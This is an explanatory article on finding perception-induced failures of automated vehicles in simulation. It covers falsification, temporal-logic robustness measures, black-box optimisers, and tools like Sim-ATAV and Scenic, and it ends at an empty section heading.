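# Searching simulations for perception errors that make vehicles unsafe: falsification, adaptive stress testing and rare-event sampling

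## What is a perception-induced failure, and why search for one in simulation?

Fully self-driving cars and cars with automatic emergency braking act on an estimate of their surroundings that software computes from sensor data. A perception-induced failure is dangerous behaviour that begins with an error in this estimate. For example, the software might miss a pedestrian, place a truck two metres to the left of its true position, or mistake a shadow for an obstacle. The car can then hit something even though the camera works, the computer runs its code as written, and the brakes respond to every command.

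Much of this software is machine-learned, so engineers cannot tell from its code which scenes will make it fail. They have to find those scenes by testing, and they test in simulation because tests on public roads could kill people. Random simulated driving reveals few failures once a system is reasonably good, so researchers have developed falsification, adaptive stress testing and rare-event sampling, which steer the tests toward failure. These methods share a vocabulary, but researchers use them to answer different questions.

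### From the camera to the brake

Driving software usually works as a chain of stages. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data many times a second. Detection finds the objects in each frame and gives each one a label and a position. Tracking links detections of the same object across frames and estimates its speed. Prediction extrapolates where the object will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage uses the previous stage's output with little checking, so an early mistake can affect the stages after it.

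This section and later ones use a simple example. One car follows 25 metres behind another, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The follower's emergency braking system has a forward camera that takes ten images a second, a neural network that finds the lead car in each image, a tracker that estimates the gap and the closing speed, and a rule that applies the brakes when the cars are closing dangerously. The lead car brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. If the follower brakes equally hard at the same instant, it stops 25 metres behind. Each tenth of a second of delay shortens the final gap by two metres, because the follower is still travelling at 20 metres per second. Suppose the network misses the lead car from the moment it starts to brake. Five missed images in a row leave a gap of 15 metres, twelve leave one metre, and with thirteen the follower hits the stopped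 car at a little over 12 km/h.

The same thirteen misses have no effect if the lead car holds its speed. Thirteen misses scattered over an hour also have no effect, because a decent tracker can follow the car through a single missed frame. The opposite error, detecting a lead car that isn't there, makes the vehicle brake hard unnecessarily, which is harmless on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry close behind.

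*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different perception errors change the odds of a crash. In the simulation, a car crossed a one-way street at a junction without signals, where five other cars had the right of way. The car's perception was left alone in 8,695 runs, and an error was inserted between perception and control in another 9,661. Hiding a crossing car multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and inventing one multiplied them by 2.2. Errors of either kind about the first car raised the odds sixfold, while errors about the third cut them to a quarter of the baseline. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived scene by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but the same rotation to the left had no detectable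 effect.

However, every one of these errors reduced the closest distance between the cars, which averaged 8.62 metres in the undisturbed runs, by 0.95 to 1.89 metres, including the errors about the third car, which made crashes rarer. A tester who counts only collisions will miss this loss of margin. The ratios come from one junction and one controller, which crashed in roughly one run in a hundred even with no errors inserted, and they would surely differ elsewhere. But they are enough to show that a vehicle's risk can't be inferred directly from its detector's error rate.

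### Hazards without a fault

The car industry's long-standing standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, whether random hardware faults or systematic faults such as software bugs. The late braking in the example is neither. For such cases, the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448, on what it calls the safety of the intended functionality, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. ISO notes that these insufficiencies matter particularly for functions that use machine learning.

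A functional insufficiency may lie in the specification, as when the designers didn't think of an uncommon road sign and so wrote no requirement for it, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short or a classifier isn't accurate enough. Either kind has no effect until a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it. In the standard's own example, which is close to the running example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a lead vehicle and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that led the system to misread the sign is the triggering condition.

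Wrong output from one component may be dangerous by itself or only in combination with other errors. In the running example, if the brake rule relies on the camera alone, it is dangerous for the network to lose the lead car in low sun. If the vehicle also has a radar, the danger arises only when the radar loses the car too. ISO also uses the term "potential triggering condition" for a circumstance whose effect nobody has yet established, and simulation is one way to establish it.

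In this vocabulary, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Residual risk* is what remains after testing and repair, including the risk from failures that nobody has found. The standard treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios in separate clauses. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a publication on testing driver assistance and automated driving, summarises the aim as safe behaviour in the known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones. It is hard to determine what evidence would show that this likelihood is low enough, and a search that returns a list of failures helps only indirectly.

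The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a camera misreading a sign because of dirt, but not because of a sticker that an attacker designed to fool it. This exclusion matters here because some search methods developed from research on attacks. In October 2025, ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision, so some of these terms may change.

### What a search needs

The *system under test* is whatever the search tries to make fail. In the running example, it could be the neural network alone or the whole braking system from camera to brake. A *disturbance* is anything the search may vary to provoke the failure. The Stanford AI Lab, in a plain-language account of the field, lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather. A single disturbance is rarely enough to make a system that operates over time fail, so the search usually looks for a sequence of them,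 and the number of possible sequences is enormous. Even if the only disturbance were to hide the lead car in some images, a ten-second run at ten images a second would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰.

The *disturbance model* is a probability distribution over such sequences, representing how likely each one is in operation. Engineers can fit it to data or base it on expert judgement. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck's driving software by adding noise to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. Their disturbance model was a bell curve centred on zero whose spread grew with distance, so that at 50 metres the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres. They chose this spread as an upper bound for a sensor that meets the requirements, and argued that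 a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. This spared them from measuring a real sensor's errors, but the resulting probabilities describe the requirement rather than any actual truck.

A *specification* states precisely what must hold. In the running example, it is that the gap to the car ahead never falls below 2 metres. Twelve missed images therefore already count as a failure, even though the cars never touch. A *counterexample* is a simulated run, together with its disturbances, that violates the specification.

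It also matters whether the vehicle's actions affect what happens next in the test. In an *open-loop* test, an engineer replays a recorded drive through the software. She can count the images in which the network misses the lead car, but if the system fails to brake, the recording still shows the gap that the original driver kept. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulator computes the next image from what the vehicle just did, so only this kind of test shows whether an error ends in a crash. If the vehicle brakes late, the lead car gets closer and fills more of the next image. The network may then find it more easily, or may lose it because the image no longer resembles its training data.

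This is a second reason for working in simulation, besides the danger of doing it on the road. A third is that identifying a perception error requires knowing the true state of the surroundings. As ISO notes in its definition of a scene, a complete and objective description exists only in a simulator; on the road, every description depends on sensors or human eyes. If the braking system estimates the gap at 40 metres when it is actually 25, researchers can find the error by comparing the estimate with the simulator's record.

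The two experiments described so far ran in closed loop but inserted their errors after the perception stage, without using camera images or a neural network. Such tests show how much error the rest of the chain can tolerate, but they don't show whether a real perception system would ever make that error. To find that out, a search has to disturb the sensor data itself, which is harder and makes up much of what follows.

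### Three questions about failure

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the field by what the tester wants to know. Here x is a sequence of disturbances, p(x) is its likelihood under the disturbance model, and f(x) is the run the simulator produces from it.

*Falsification* searches for any x for which f(x) violates the specification. It tests whether the system can fail at all in this setting, and it needs no disturbance model. However, an unconstrained search may return a noise pattern that is extremely unlikely to occur on a real road.

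*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the x with the largest p(x) among those that lead to a violation. This shows how the system would most plausibly fail, which helps an engineer decide what to repair first, though the result is only as accurate as p(x).

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system fails. The quantity sought is

P(fail) = E[ 1{f(x) violates the specification} ],

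that is, draw x from the disturbance model, score 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, and take the average over all draws. Corso and colleagues single out this task as the one that matters for acceptance and certification.

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Suppose that the running example had one failure with a probability of one in ten million per run, and five hundred others with a probability of one in fifty million each. Falsification might return any of the 501. Most-likely failure analysis would return the first, but repairing it would remove only about one per cent of the total probability of failure, which is about one in 100,000 per run.

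All three tasks treat the system as a *black box*, meaning that the search feeds in disturbances and observes what happens without analyzing the software's internals. The alternative is formal verification, which proves that no disturbance within a stated set can cause a violation. According to the Stanford AI Lab, methods that analyze the internals have improved for small neural networks but do not scale to the large ones in use. A black-box search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, and the lab lists as an open question how confident one can be in a system after such a search.

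The current textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), keeps much of this framing, and three of its four authors also wrote the survey. It begins with how to formulate a validation problem, then groups falsification and failure probability estimation under failure analysis by sampling. It then covers formal methods, explainability and the monitoring of systems while they run.

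### Why random testing is slow

The simplest way to find failures is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the simulator repeatedly with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model. The share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, but rare failures take many runs to find. If a failure occurs on average once in a million runs, it takes a million runs on average to see one. There is still a 37 per cent chance of seeing none after a million runs, and a 5 per cent chance after three million.

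In the truck experiment, Warner and colleagues needed a little over 26 hours for 2,000 random runs, or 47 seconds each. At that pace, a million runs would take one machine eighteen months. Splitting them across many rented machines would be faster and, at the $1.20 an hour they quote, would cost about $16,000, which a truck maker can afford. But a million runs would produce only one failure, while estimating the failure rate takes many, and each new version of the software would need a new estimate.

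Their 2,000 runs, in which another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck on a highway, produced no collision. A truck that collided once in every 10,000 runs would still get through 2,000 runs without a collision about four times out of five. A simple textbook driver model, tested randomly for comparison, crashed in 40 per cent of its runs, so results on such models are a poor guide to how hard failures are to find in a commercial system. Warner and colleagues did find collisions with two guided searches, each trained for 1,000 runs and then tried on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the noise, caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of those 300 runs. The other search, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, caused nine collisions, but its noise was far more probable under the disturbance model.

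Both searches were designed to cause collisions, so neither figure is the truck's failure rate. They did better than random sampling because they also learned from runs without a collision. This required a measure of how close each of those runs came to a crash, and both searches used the smallest distance between the truck and the other vehicle.

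## How is unsafe behaviour turned into a number that a search can lower?

In both searches on the truck, the number to lower was the smallest distance between the two vehicles. That works when a collision is the only concern, but many safety requirements also involve timing and order. For example, the car may have to start braking within a second of the lead car, or keep its distance until it has stopped. Researchers write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Fixed rules then convert a formula and a simulated run into a *robustness value*, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Falsification is then a minimisation problem, in which the search looks for disturbances that bring the value below zero.

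### Writing the requirement

A signal is any quantity the simulator records over time, such as the gap or the follower's speed. The smallest formulas, called predicates, are comparisons that are true or false at each instant, such as "the gap is at least 2 metres". The operators "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates, while "always", "eventually" and "until" refer to an interval of time.

The running example's specification is "always, from the start of the run to its end, gap ≥ 2". *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) uses the same formula for an automated braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. Operators can also be nested. For example, "whenever the lead car brakes, the follower brakes within a second" is an "always" applied to an if-then statement whose second half is an "eventually" limited to one second. Logicians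 treat "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so it needs no rule of its own. A tester usually wants some "eventually" in the specification, because a car that never moves satisfies most formulas that begin with "always".

### From a formula to a number

In *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, Jeannin, Chen and colleagues credit the modern robustness value to Fainekos and Pappas, and to Donzé and Maler. The rules for calculating this value start from the predicates and work upwards.

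| Formula | True when | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| gap ≥ 2 | the gap is now at least 2 metres | gap − 2 |
| not A | A is false | minus the value of A |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of the two values |
| always A | A is true at every instant of the interval | the smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A | A is true at some instant of the interval | the largest value of A in the interval |
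| A until B | B is true at some instant of the interval, and A is true up to then | at each instant, take the smaller of B's value and A's lowest value so far; the result is the largest of these |

Suppose the simulator records gaps of 9, 5, 3.1 and 2.4 metres as the follower closes on the stopped lead car. Subtracting the required 2 metres gives margins of 7, 3, 1.1 and 0.4. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin, so the run scores 0.4 and passes. If the last gap is 1.6 metres instead, the smallest margin is −0.4 and the run is a counterexample. A score of exactly zero does not determine whether the run passes.

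Suppose the follower's speeds at the same four instants are 10, 6, 2 and 0.8 metres per second, and the requirement is that the gap stays at least 2 metres until the speed is at most 1. The speed predicate has values of −9, −5, −1 and 0.2. Only at the last instant are both parts positive, so the run's score is the smaller of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.2. But the 0.2 is a speed and the 0.4 is a distance, so the comparison has no physical meaning. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must be past position 5 with more than 30 per cent of its battery left. At position 6 the robot scores 1 whether the battery is at 31 per cent or full. The paper scales every signal to a common range before comparing them, which fixes the units, but the tester must still choose the ranges.

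A robustness value of 0.4 means that the gap could have been almost 0.4 metres smaller throughout the run without breaking the rule. It doesn't measure how much more disturbance the system could take. In the running example, each further missed image shrinks the gap by 2 metres, so one more missed image would make a run that scores 0.4 fail. The value also doesn't measure how likely the disturbances were.

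### What the minimum leaves out

The "always" rule scores a run only by its worst instant. The first run, with gaps of 9, 5, 3.1 and 2.4 metres, therefore scores 0.4, as does a run with gaps of 3, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.5 metres. But the second vehicle was close to the limit throughout, so there were more moments when a small extra error could have made it breach the limit. A search that uses only the scores has no basis for choosing the second run over the first as a starting point.

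Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum with averages. For "always", let m₁ to m_N be the scaled margins at the N recorded instants. Their arithmetic-geometric mean robustness is

[(1 + m₁)(1 + m₂) … (1 + m_N)]^(1/N) − 1, if every margin is positive;

(the sum of the negative margins) / N, otherwise.

If gaps range from 0 to 10 metres, the scaled margin is (gap − 2)/10. The first run then scores 0.26 and the second 0.06. A run that violates the requirement by dipping to 1.6 metres at one of four instants scores −0.01, and a run that stays at 1.6 metres throughout scores −0.04. The sign always matches that of the traditional value, a property called soundness.

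Smooth cumulative robustness, from Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, makes two changes. Under "eventually" it adds up the margins over all the instants at which the condition holds, instead of keeping the best one. In their example, two signals that both score 1 by the traditional rule score 2.5 and 7.5, because the second reaches the target sooner and stays longer. The other change is to replace each minimum with a smooth approximation,

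−(1/β) ln(e^(−βm₁) + … + e^(−βm_N)),

which lets every instant contribute a little. This is the change that matters for the 2-metre rule, which contains no "eventually". The constant β sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. For the margins 7, 3, 1.1 and 0.4, β = 10 gives 0.40, but β = 1 gives −0.05, a violation that never happened. A tester who searches with the smooth version should therefore check each counterexample against the exact rule. Haghighi and colleagues also keep separate totals for the satisfied and violated parts of a run. The positive total is zero for every violating run, so it can't rank violations by severity.

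Both measures come from research on designing controllers. There the designer tries to raise the value, and a smooth measure helps because the designer can follow its slope. Haghighi and colleagues found that a controller tuned on their measure met its specification in 44.9 per cent of noisy runs, compared with 10.5 per cent for one tuned on the traditional value. A black-box search usually has no slope to follow, so it depends on the order in which a measure ranks the runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared these rankings.

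The method estimates how often the braking system fails. It simulates 100 runs at a time, ranks them by robustness value and uses the lowest-ranked runs to make failures more common in the next batch. With the traditional, arithmetic-geometric and smooth cumulative measures, the estimated failure probabilities after ten batches were 5.0, 6.8 and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, and 52, 41 and 40 of the final 100 runs failed. The standard errors of the first two estimates are more than half the size of the estimates, so the three estimates are hard to distinguish.

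By the third batch, however, the searches had learned visibly different patterns of missed detections. Innes and Ramamoorthy also used each measure to find the least safe of 10,000 random runs. By the traditional value, it was the run with the smallest single gap. By the arithmetic-geometric mean, it was a run whose smallest gap was slightly larger but which stayed close for longer. The smooth measure gave a run between these two. They conclude that the choice of measure may matter when only a few batches can be run. Their test was an easy case for the traditional value, though, with one "always", one signal and one approach to a braking car. Specifications that mix several signals might separate the measures more.

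None of the three measures helps the search when a disturbance leaves the gap unchanged. In the running example, the score stays at 23 however many images are missed before the lead car brakes, and averaging 23s guides the search no better than taking their minimum. The measures also don't account for timing, although perception errors often act as delays. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) proposes a value that covers shifts of a signal in time as well as in space.

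### Judging the vehicle or judging its perception

The formulas so far describe what the vehicle does, but a tester can instead write a specification for the perception system's output. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) tested a lidar perception system this way in *How Do We Fail?*. They counted a tracking failure when the system's estimate of another vehicle's position was more than 2 metres off or the system lost track of the vehicle. They counted a prediction failure when the vehicle's predicted final position was more than 15 metres off.

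Such a specification is much easier to check. It needs only sensor data recorded on real roads and the labelled true positions of the objects, without a planner, a brake model or simulated traffic that reacts. But the test is open-loop, so any harm has to be inferred. In one case from Delecki and colleagues, simulated rain made a car that was pulling straight ahead at a traffic light appear to turn into the test vehicle's lane. They write that this "could" cause needless hard braking.

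The size of a perception error is also a poor measure of its danger. An error of 2 metres matters little for a car parked across the street, while an error of 1.5 metres that places a cyclist outside the vehicle's path when the cyclist is in it passes the specification and may kill someone. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, add that learned components have no agreed formal definition of correctness. They specify the vehicle's behaviour instead, requiring it always to stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle, and count a misclassified image as a counterexample only if it causes the vehicle to break that rule.

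Vehicle-level specifications also have a weakness, because the verdict depends on the planner and the traffic in the test. A detector that loses the lead car can still pass if that car never brakes. In *Testing "it" in an open world assumption* (2023), Fainekos, a researcher at Toyota, argues for system-level requirements but gives an example that combines perception and vehicle behaviour. If the vehicle's localisation error is large during the next second and it has not detected some visible objects, it must not crash within the next five seconds. A run violates this formula only if it includes a large localisation error, a missed object and a collision. The formula filters out harmless misdetections and crashes unrelated to perception, although a perception error may not be the cause of a collision that follows within five seconds.

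### Who sets the limits

Delecki and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 metres to capture predictions that get another driver's intention badly wrong, and say that in practice manufacturers and policy makers should set such thresholds. For now, researchers mostly set their own. Innes and Ramamoorthy require an emergency braking system to keep at least 2 metres from the car ahead, while Dreossi and colleagues require 5. Innes and Ramamoorthy call any shorter distance a crash, but they measure from the camera behind the windscreen to the back of the car ahead, so the gap between the bumpers is smaller than the distance they report.

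The choice of threshold has a large effect on the failure probability. In the running example, thirteen missed images in a row cause contact, twelve break the 2-metre rule, and eleven break a 5-metre rule. If the network missed each image independently with a probability of one in a hundred, eleven misses in a row would be ten thousand times as likely as thirteen. Real misses tend to cluster, which would narrow the ratio, but a failure probability still means little unless its threshold is given.

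### Crashes that the vehicle could not prevent

Fainekos calls "never crash" an insufficient specification and asks, "unless what?" If the search controls the other cars, it can lower the robustness value most quickly by steering one of them into the vehicle under test. That crash is a valid counterexample, but an engineer learns nothing from it about the vehicle's perception or braking. Adaptive stress testing can discourage such crashes through its reward; the alternative is to rewrite the specification.

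Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, measured how common the problem is. They simulated a vehicle on a three-lane highway with two other cars that manoeuvred at random, and judged every run by two formulas. One required only that the vehicles keep a minimum distance. The other encoded Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, which they applied only to the vehicle being tested. Once its distances to another car become unsafe, that vehicle must limit its acceleration during a short reaction time and then brake or steer away at a minimum rate.

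Of 1,000 random runs, 594 broke the distance rule, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues set aside 384 of those as meaningless because the vehicle had met its responsibilities. An optimiser that lowered the distance formula's robustness value raised the violations to 980 in 1,000, 406 of them meaningless for the same reason. The stricter formula also flagged 19 random runs in which the vehicle behaved irresponsibly without coming too close to anything.

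These counts depend on the rules' assumptions. The printed parameters assume the car in front brakes at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared, and require the car behind to brake at 4 or more. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the one behind needs at most 72 metres to stop, including half a second of reaction, and the one in front needs at least 80, so any gap would count as safe. Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose the values for demonstration and warn that they may be unrealistic. Whether a vehicle meets the rules is also a question of blame, and an alert driver might have avoided some of the 384.

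The responsibility rules were better than distance for judging runs but worse as a target for the search. When the optimiser lowered the rules' robustness value directly, only 58 of 350 runs (17 per cent) broke the rules, compared with 23 per cent of the random runs and 59 per cent of the runs from the search on distance. Hekmatnejad and colleagues don't explain the drop, and a single search of 350 runs is weak evidence. On these figures, a tester would do better to search on distance and then use the responsibility rules to sort the results.

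## How does optimisation find a failing scenario when the input is an image?

An optimiser searches for disturbances that lower the robustness value. It proposes some disturbances, the simulator runs the vehicle with them, and a monitor computes the robustness value of the run. The optimiser then uses that value to make its next proposal. This process repeats until a value falls below zero or the simulation budget runs out.

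The loop works well when the disturbances consist of a few numbers, but a camera image contains millions. Researchers therefore let the optimiser vary a short description of the scene, such as a car's position and the brightness of the light, and a computer draws the image from that description.

### Four ways to choose the next run

A black-box search has no gradient to follow, and Corso and colleagues add that the problem usually has many local minima. These are runs that any small change would make safer, even though a much more dangerous run exists elsewhere. The optimisers differ mainly in how they avoid getting stuck in these minima.

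*Simulated annealing* keeps one current run and tries random changes to it. It always adopts a change that lowers the score, and adopts one that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). The tester usually increases β during the search. With β = 1, a change that widens the smallest margin from 3 metres to 4 has a 37 per cent chance of adoption, and with β = 5 the chance is under 1 per cent. Accepting some higher scores early on lets the search leave a shallow local minimum. The method relies on similar scenes having similar scores. A random step can leave the permitted range, for example by making the amount of fog negative. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to pick a random direction, calculate the distance to the limit in that direction, and choose a point within that distance.

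*Evolutionary algorithms* keep a population of runs. They combine parts of the low-scoring ones, perhaps taking the height of the sun from one run and the colour of the lead car from another, and then make random changes. They can handle both on-off and continuous settings and have worked in very large search spaces, but they are not guaranteed to converge. Combining runs helps only if whatever made each one dangerous still has that effect in the new run.

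The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of runs from a probability distribution, keeps the lowest-scoring few, called the elite, and refits the distribution to them before drawing the next batch. If the distribution is a bell curve, refitting means computing the mean and spread of the elite. Innes and Ramamoorthy's search for missed detections follows this pattern. According to Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, the method assumes that each batch is large enough to represent the score and that the first distribution is wide enough to cover the region of interest. A bell curve also has only one peak, so if the vehicle fails both in low sun and in heavy fog, the curve may narrow around one of these conditions and lose the other. Moss proposes a version with several peaks, and another that uses every past run to build an approximation of the score that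 takes little compute.

*Bayesian optimisation* relies on such an approximation. After each run, it updates a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, that gives every untried scene a predicted score and an uncertainty. It then runs a scene that has a dangerous predicted score or high uncertainty. This suits slow simulators, because computing a prediction takes far less time than running a simulation, and it can handle scores that vary between repeats of the same run. But Gaussian processes scale poorly to many dimensions and many runs, so some versions use one coarse model for the whole space and finer ones for promising regions.

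All four stall when the score is flat. This can happen when missed images leave the gap unchanged, but also when the network finds the car in every image. The vehicle then brakes at the same moment and gets the same score each time, even if the network is close to missing the car, so an optimiser has no more information than a random sampler.

### From 1.8 million numbers to three

A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each between 0 and 255. The number of possible images is 256 raised to the power of 1.8 million, which has about 4.3 million digits. A ten-second run needs a hundred such images. Nearly all possible images are coloured noise that no camera on a road would record.

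Dreossi and colleagues search over three numbers instead of pixels. The numbers set the sideways position of a car, its distance, and the brightness of the picture, and each ranges from 0 to 1, so the search space is a cube. A program turns each triple into a picture of a car on a desert road. The triple (0, 0, 0) gives a dark picture with the car close by on the left, and (1, 1, 1) gives a bright one with the car far away on the right.

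Researchers who study attacks often instead alter the pixels of an existing image slightly until the network misreads it. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, call this searching in "image space". They search in "configuration space", the settings of the scene. A failure found there comes with a description that an engineer can act on, such as a dim picture with the car in the middle of the road. However, the search can only find failures that its settings can express. If no setting puts bicycles on car roofs, the search can't reveal that a network misses cars carrying them.

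### Searching only where perception matters

Even with three numbers, simulating the whole vehicle for every picture is wasteful, because in many situations the network's answer makes no difference. Dreossi and colleagues avoid this by analysing the vehicle and the network separately and then recombining them. Their main test case is a braking system that approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance below 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a neural network to trigger its warning mode. The specification is that no collision happens. The method has five steps.

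1. Assume that the network is always right. The pictures no longer matter, so the only inputs left are the initial speed and distance. A search tool sorts combinations of the two into safe runs and crashes. The crashes aren't perception failures, because they happen even with perfect perception.
2. Assume that the network is always wrong, and sort the combinations again.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe under the first assumption and crash under the second. Dreossi and colleagues call this set the *region of uncertainty*.
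4. Generate pictures for the distances in this region and run the network alone on them, without simulating the vehicle, to find the ones it misclassifies.
5. Simulate the full system, with the real network, on each misclassified picture. If the vehicle crashes, the run is a counterexample. If not, update the region and repeat from step 4.

In the running example, a lead car that never brakes is safe under both assumptions, so the method would use no pictures to test it. A lead car that brakes to a stop is safe under the first assumption but gets hit under the second, so it stays in the search.

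The two assumptions are extremes, and a network that detects the car only intermittently might cause tracking errors that neither reveals. Such a scene could pass under both assumptions and be dropped from the search. This weakness matters less for a single stationary obstacle than for moving traffic.

### Two classifiers and a cow

Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers trained on the general-purpose ImageNet collection. They first mapped where each network failed, using 1,000 pictures chosen with a *low-discrepancy sequence*, which spreads points through a space more evenly than random draws do. They then fitted a simple function to the results to predict each network's answer anywhere in the cube. The function's predictions differed from AlexNet's answers on 8.7 per cent of 300 random pictures, and from Inception-v3's on 17.3 per cent.

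AlexNet tended to find the car in either lane but miss it in the middle of the road, which suggests that its training pictures included too few cars there. Inception-v3 missed fewer cars overall. One of its misses was surrounded by correct answers, so a search that moves gradually toward worse scores would probably not have found it.

In the full simulation with AlexNet, the vehicle crashed when it started at 25 miles per hour from 40 metres away and the picture was dim, with the other car in the middle of the road. It also crashed when it started at 27 miles per hour from 45 metres away and at 31 miles per hour from 56 metres away. Three other candidates were harmless, and the vehicle kept between 7.4 and 9.9 metres from the obstacle. To check that the picture was responsible for the crashes, Dreossi and colleagues took two of them and moved the other car to the side of the picture, without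 changing the speed or distance. AlexNet then recognised the car, and the vehicle stayed at least 9.1 metres away in one case and 12.4 metres in the other.

The crashes had robustness values of about −24. Under this specification, the value is the smallest distance in metres, so the simulated vehicle travelled about 24 metres past the point of impact. But a car braking at 6 metres per second squared, as in the running example, stops from 25 miles per hour in about 10 metres, well within the radar's 30. So the crashes depended on the modelled controller and brakes as well as on AlexNet, and a vehicle that braked harder might have avoided them despite the same misclassification.

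Inception-v3's isolated miss did not matter because it occurred at a distance of 4.88 metres, where the system uses radar instead of the camera.

The second test case used Udacity's driving simulator. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network on 800 road pictures to detect cows, and it classified 95 per cent of another 200 correctly. They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, its rotation, and the strength of red in the image, and found a cluster of misclassified pictures and an isolated one. This time they skipped the two assumptions and went straight to simulating the misclassified pictures. Most of the ones they tried led the car to hit the cow.

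These experiments show that the method can trace a crash to a particular weakness of a network. They don't show how many simulations it saves, because Dreossi and colleagues didn't run an ordinary search of the whole system for comparison. The researchers also linked the three numbers to the vehicle's situation by hand, which would be much harder for a real car with several sensors and a stream of changing images.

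### Tools and scenario languages

Dreossi and colleagues used an existing tool, Breach, for the vehicle half of the analysis. Breach and a similar tool, S-TaLiRo, take a simulation model and a temporal logic formula, compute the robustness value of each run, and search for a violation. *ANTI-CARLA* (2022) describes S-TaLiRo as a MATLAB tool with an optimisation engine and a random sampler. With these tools, an engineer who can write a requirement as a formula no longer needs to program a new search for it. But both tools came from work on control systems, and Dreossi and colleagues had to write the picture generator and the analysis of the network themselves to use Breach with a camera.

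Tuncali and colleagues built Sim-ATAV to include the camera in the simulation loop from the start. Its simulator renders a three-dimensional scene, the perception system processes the images, and the vehicle acts on the result. Dreossi and colleagues first look for misclassified still images and then check whether they cause a crash, whereas Sim-ATAV guides its search with a score for the whole run. The search can therefore take account of errors that are harmful only in sequence, but it must render and simulate a full run for each candidate scenario.

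Sim-ATAV also handles settings chosen from a list, such as a car's colour, which have no small step from one value to the next. For these it uses *covering arrays*, an idea from software testing. Ten settings with four values each have over a million combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every pair of values from any two settings at least once. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs accounted for more than 90 per cent of software failures. This may not hold for neural networks, because their errors don't arise from a programmer's branching rules.

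In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), the group combined the two kinds of search. They ran a covering array of 195 tests. For each requirement, they then picked the run that came closest to violating it without doing so, and started simulated annealing from there, with up to 300 more simulations.

Sim-ATAV can also search for the robustness value closest to zero instead of the lowest value. This corresponds to a collision at very low speed. Tuncali and colleagues argue that these "glancing" cases are valuable to designers because they lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. A search for the lowest value tends to find high-speed crashes, some of which no vehicle could have avoided.

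Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets a tester describe a scene as a set of constraints and probabilities, for example a car parked near the kerb at a slightly wrong angle. The computer then generates as many concrete scenes as needed. The tester can also rule out absurd scenes before the search begins, such as a car standing inside a building. VerifAI, also from Berkeley, connects these descriptions to a simulator, a specification and a choice of search methods. Researchers have used it to redesign a camera-guided system for taxiing aircraft.

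More recent tools make it easier to swap the driving system under test. ANTI-CARLA was designed to test any driving software in the open-source simulator CARLA. *Drivora* (2026) connects 12 driving systems to one testing engine and can run simulations in parallel. It leaves a broad comparison of search techniques across driving systems to future work, so evidence on which techniques work best still comes from smaller studies.

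### Does guidance beat random sampling?

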